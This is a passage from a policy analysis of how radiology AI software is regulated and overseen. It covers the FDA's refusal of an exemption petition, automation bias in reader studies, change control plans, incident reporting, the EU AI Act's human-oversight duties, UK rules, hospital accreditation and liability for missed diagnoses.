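The FDA rejected the claim that radiologists would readily detect harmful changes. It said that, for an individual patient, nobody may know whether the radiologist's and the software's findings match the true disease until the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. It gave the example of screening mammography, where a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. A missed cancer is even harder to notice, because a woman whose mammogram looks normal does not get a biopsy.

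The FDA also objected that the petition let each manufacturer assess its own product's risk and decide how much monitoring was enough, and gave the agency no way to evaluate the plan. It argued that detection and diagnosis software need different tests, so experience with one does not establish competence in the other. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that the agency also concluded it had no legal power to grant the exemption.

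According to the letter, over several years the FDA put every 510(k) submission under one product code on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of the manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software. Harrison.ai argues that if every submission falls short, the FDA should re-examine its expectations. That may be right, since a hold only pauses a review until the company answers the agency's questions, and the software may turn out to be fine. But the statistic also undermines the petition's assumption that a company with one clearance knows how to test the next product.

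Harrison.ai now favours a narrower reform, in which the FDA would accept tests of the software alone instead of studies in which radiologists read the same cases with and without it. Its reasons are that such studies are expensive and that clinicians routinely verify what the AI suggests. The American College of Radiology was open to a similar change for exempt products, provided that only qualified readers used them.

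The experiments on automation bias are a good reason to keep reader studies. The British readers in the eye-tracking study became much more likely to miss a cancer when the software had missed it too. A test of the software alone would have counted its misses correctly but not measured their effect on the readers. Reader studies can also fail to measure this effect if they include few cases that the software gets wrong, so the FDA could reasonably ask for more of those cases.

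The refusal keeps an independent check in place, but not a very demanding one, since very few cleared radiology devices have a registered prospective trial.

### Updates agreed in advance

The FDA suggested that manufacturers could achieve some of the petition's aims with a predetermined change control plan. Normally, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness requires a new submission. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then release the updates it covers without a new submission.

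For example, a plan might let a company retrain its mammography model on images from a new scanner, as long as sensitivity on a fixed set of test cases stays above 90%. Such a plan could have shortened the wait for a better model in the Swiss study, where the AI flagged far fewer cancers on Philips images than on others. RSNA agrees that software that cannot change may become less safe as patients and scanners change.

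These plans help less with Harrison.ai's original problem. The company wants to sell tools that cover many more findings, and it argues that the main obstacle is the evidence the FDA expects for those tools, with or without a plan.

An update approved under a plan can also make some patients worse off. The newer version in the Norwegian study gave some cancers lower scores, but it would probably have passed any sensible test of average performance. A hospital can check for such changes only if it knows it has a new version and can still run the old one.

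RSNA therefore wants manufacturers to publish detailed version histories and keep earlier versions available. It also wants change control plans to become compulsory. These plans were still voluntary when RSNA wrote to the FDA in February 2026, but the legal definition of one category, software that takes measurements from images, now includes one. The definition appears in the Federal Register order *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), which took effect on June 17, 2026.

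### Errors that never become incident reports

US rules require a manufacturer to notify the FDA when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and such injuries to the manufacturer. Many of these reports appear in a public database called MAUDE.

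All of these duties begin when someone learns of a problem. The American College of Radiology calls MAUDE inadequate for radiology AI because it relies on complaints. Radiologists who disagree with the software write their own opinion in the report, and they rarely file a complaint because the error they caught did no harm. The errors they miss also go unreported, since nobody knows about them.

Suppose software fails to mark a lung nodule, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient is diagnosed with cancer two years later. To report the software, someone has to look back at the first scan and see the nodule, find out that AI analysed that scan, recover its output, and conclude that it may have influenced the radiologist. If each of these four steps happened half the time, about six in every 100 such cases would lead to a report. The real share is unknown. A product with no reports in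 the database may be very safe, or its errors may never have been traced to it.

The college proposed a separate channel through which hospitals and registries could report performance problems to the FDA, along with random audits of how manufacturers monitor their products. It also wanted the FDA to make participation in an independent national registry a condition of any exemption. The college runs such a registry, so it has an interest in that proposal. RSNA asked that users, as well as vendors, be able to report directly to the FDA. A hospital may run several companies' tools on the same scan, and no vendor can see how they affect one another.

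These proposals would make it easier to report a known error. They would help less with an error that both the software and the radiologist make, which is usually discovered only through a later diagnosis or an independent rereading.

### European certificates and the duty of human oversight

According to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*, the FDA moved some detection software into Class II in January 2020, and the new classification applied to products designed to work with doctors rather than replace them. But Europe has certified products that report some exams without a radiologist.

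The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies diagnostic software by how much harm a decision based on it could do. Software is in Class IIa by default, Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. This rule has no separate class for software that works without a radiologist.

For a Class IIb product, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, one of the private organisations authorised to check devices. The notified body audits the company's quality system and examines the technical files, including the clinical evidence, for a representative sample of its devices. After certification, the manufacturer must update a safety report at least once a year. It must also tell the authorities about serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them. This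 reporting duty has the same weakness as the American one, because it starts only when the company learns of an incident.

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems. These include software that needs a notified body's certificate under device law, and so most diagnostic imaging AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output and stop it. The article also names automation bias as something they should remain aware of.

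Awareness may not help much, since a course on AI did not protect the physicians in the randomised trial described earlier from faulty advice.

Article 14 does not explicitly require a person to check every result. A screening programme could argue that it oversees autonomous reporting effectively if it rereads a random sample, watches the scores and can switch the software off. It is unclear whether regulators will accept that argument. The Act also requires hospitals to keep the system's logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is far too short for breast screening, because interval cancers can take years to appear.

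None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet, because an amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed them. According to law firms' summaries, the duties will apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned, to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices. The earlier date of December 2, 2027 is for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

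Lawmakers also argued over whether the Act should apply directly to medical devices. The European Parliament had proposed leaving the Act's requirements to device law. The campaign group Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that medical AI would then still be labelled high-risk but carry no meaningful duties to match. Manufacturers wanted a single set of rules but lost, and MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption while medical devices did not.

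The final text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows the European Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection.

Products already on sale may be exempt from the new duties for years. The Act does not apply retroactively, so a system marketed before the deadline has to comply only if its maker significantly modifies it. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes a member of the European Parliament who calls this exemption a loophole. Vara's software for autonomous breast screening, certified in September 2026, could benefit from it. But developers update AI products often, and a large enough update would trigger the duties.

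The rules may change again before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI and limiting the AI Act's role. On December 3, 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wanted hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, and proposed that some updates no longer trigger a full reassessment. This is a negotiating position, so the 2028 date and the existing duties remain law.

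### Two systems in the United Kingdom

The EU's device rules still apply in Northern Ireland, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them, according to the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*. If the EU adopts the proposed revision of device law, the revision will apply there too.

England, Scotland and Wales have their own device regulations, also enforced by the MHRA. Transitional arrangements have allowed many products with a European CE mark onto the market. Since June 2025, manufacturers there have had stricter duties to collect evidence on products in use and report serious incidents. Doctors and patients can also report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

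Even if software has a CE mark, a British hospital may not be allowed to let it report alone. Radiation-protection rules from 2017 require hospitals to ensure that the record contains a clinical evaluation of every medical X-ray exposure, including CT and mammography. The rules assign such tasks to trained staff, so a hospital that wanted software to report alone would need to establish who is legally making that evaluation.

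### Accrediting the hospital

Clearance and certification apply to a product, but many of the failures described earlier depend on where a hospital uses it. A threshold that suits one scanner may be wrong for another, and software that is safe with attentive readers may be unsafe when they are exhausted. Accreditation could cover these local conditions because an outside body would assess the radiology department as well as the product.

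The American College of Radiology accredits imaging facilities and runs ARCH-AI, a voluntary recognition programme for sites that use AI. It plans to base an AI accreditation programme on its new practice parameter, a professional guideline. Accredited sites would need a quality programme that oversees each model before, during and after its introduction. A practice parameter is not legally binding, though courts may treat it as evidence of good practice.

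US federal rules for mammography offer a precedent. Facilities must be accredited and certified to perform mammograms, and they must follow up positive results and compare the radiologist's findings with the pathology results. If a facility learns that a woman it examined later developed breast cancer, it must review her earlier mammograms. Regulators could extend this review to AI by requiring the facility to recover the software's output for those exams. This review would still miss cancers the facility never hears about.

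Cost is the main objection to strict accreditation. The college notes that US radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Large hospitals may be able to do this work without dedicated payment, but small practices often have to trust the manufacturer. Strict accreditation without funding could therefore discourage small practices from using good software, or turn the required monitoring into paperwork.

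### When a patient sues

In a typical negligence claim, the patient has to show that a doctor or hospital fell below the standard of reasonable care and that this caused harm. Courts have decided few cases about radiology AI, so much of what follows applies general principles to new situations.

Responsibility is clearest when a radiologist signs a wrong draft. By signing, the radiologist adopts the text as a medical opinion, and it is unlikely to be a defence that software wrote it. A court would ask whether a competent radiologist should have caught the error by looking at the scan. The hospital might share the blame if it set reading targets that left no time for checking. A patient could also sue the manufacturer, and FDA clearance would give the company limited protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a device with 510(k) clearance,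 partly because that review had tested the device's equivalence to an older one rather than its safety.

A radiologist who overrules a correct AI faces a different problem, because the ignored warning is on record. In a mock-jury experiment published in 2025 by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, participants read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had found it than if the AI had missed it too. The participants read a short description and did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate over real evidence, so the result suggests how jurors might react but does not establish a legal rule.

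An ignored flag looks more damning in hindsight than it was. At the 10% cancer prevalence used earlier for the breast ultrasound tool, 82% of the women it flagged did not have cancer, so a radiologist who dismissed one of those flags would usually have been right. If courts treated every dismissed flag as evidence of carelessness, radiologists would have a reason to order more scans and biopsies for healthy patients. Two readers in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel legally compelled to follow up a mark they doubted.

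Regulation can affect these cases indirectly. The American College of Radiology told the FDA that exempting a product from 510(k) review would not itself change liability law, but might influence what courts expect of a radiologist who uses it.

If no radiologist saw the exam, there is no individual reading to judge, so a patient would have to bring a claim against the hospital or screening programme that chose the software and its threshold, or against the manufacturer. A new EU directive makes claims against manufacturers easier. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a patient harmed by a defect does not have to prove that the company was careless. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

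One missed cancer would not necessarily make the product defective. If a manufacturer states that its software misses 3% of cancers and it performs as stated, a patient whose cancer it missed may have to argue that this rate was unacceptable, or that the hospital used the software on the wrong scanner or at the wrong threshold. The cancer may also have been invisible at the time, as most cancers in the Swiss review of interval cancers seem to have been.

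A patient can make any of these arguments only if she knows that software alone cleared her exam and if the records still exist. A screening programme can help by stating in her result letter that no radiologist read the mammogram and keeping the exam records until long after her next screen.
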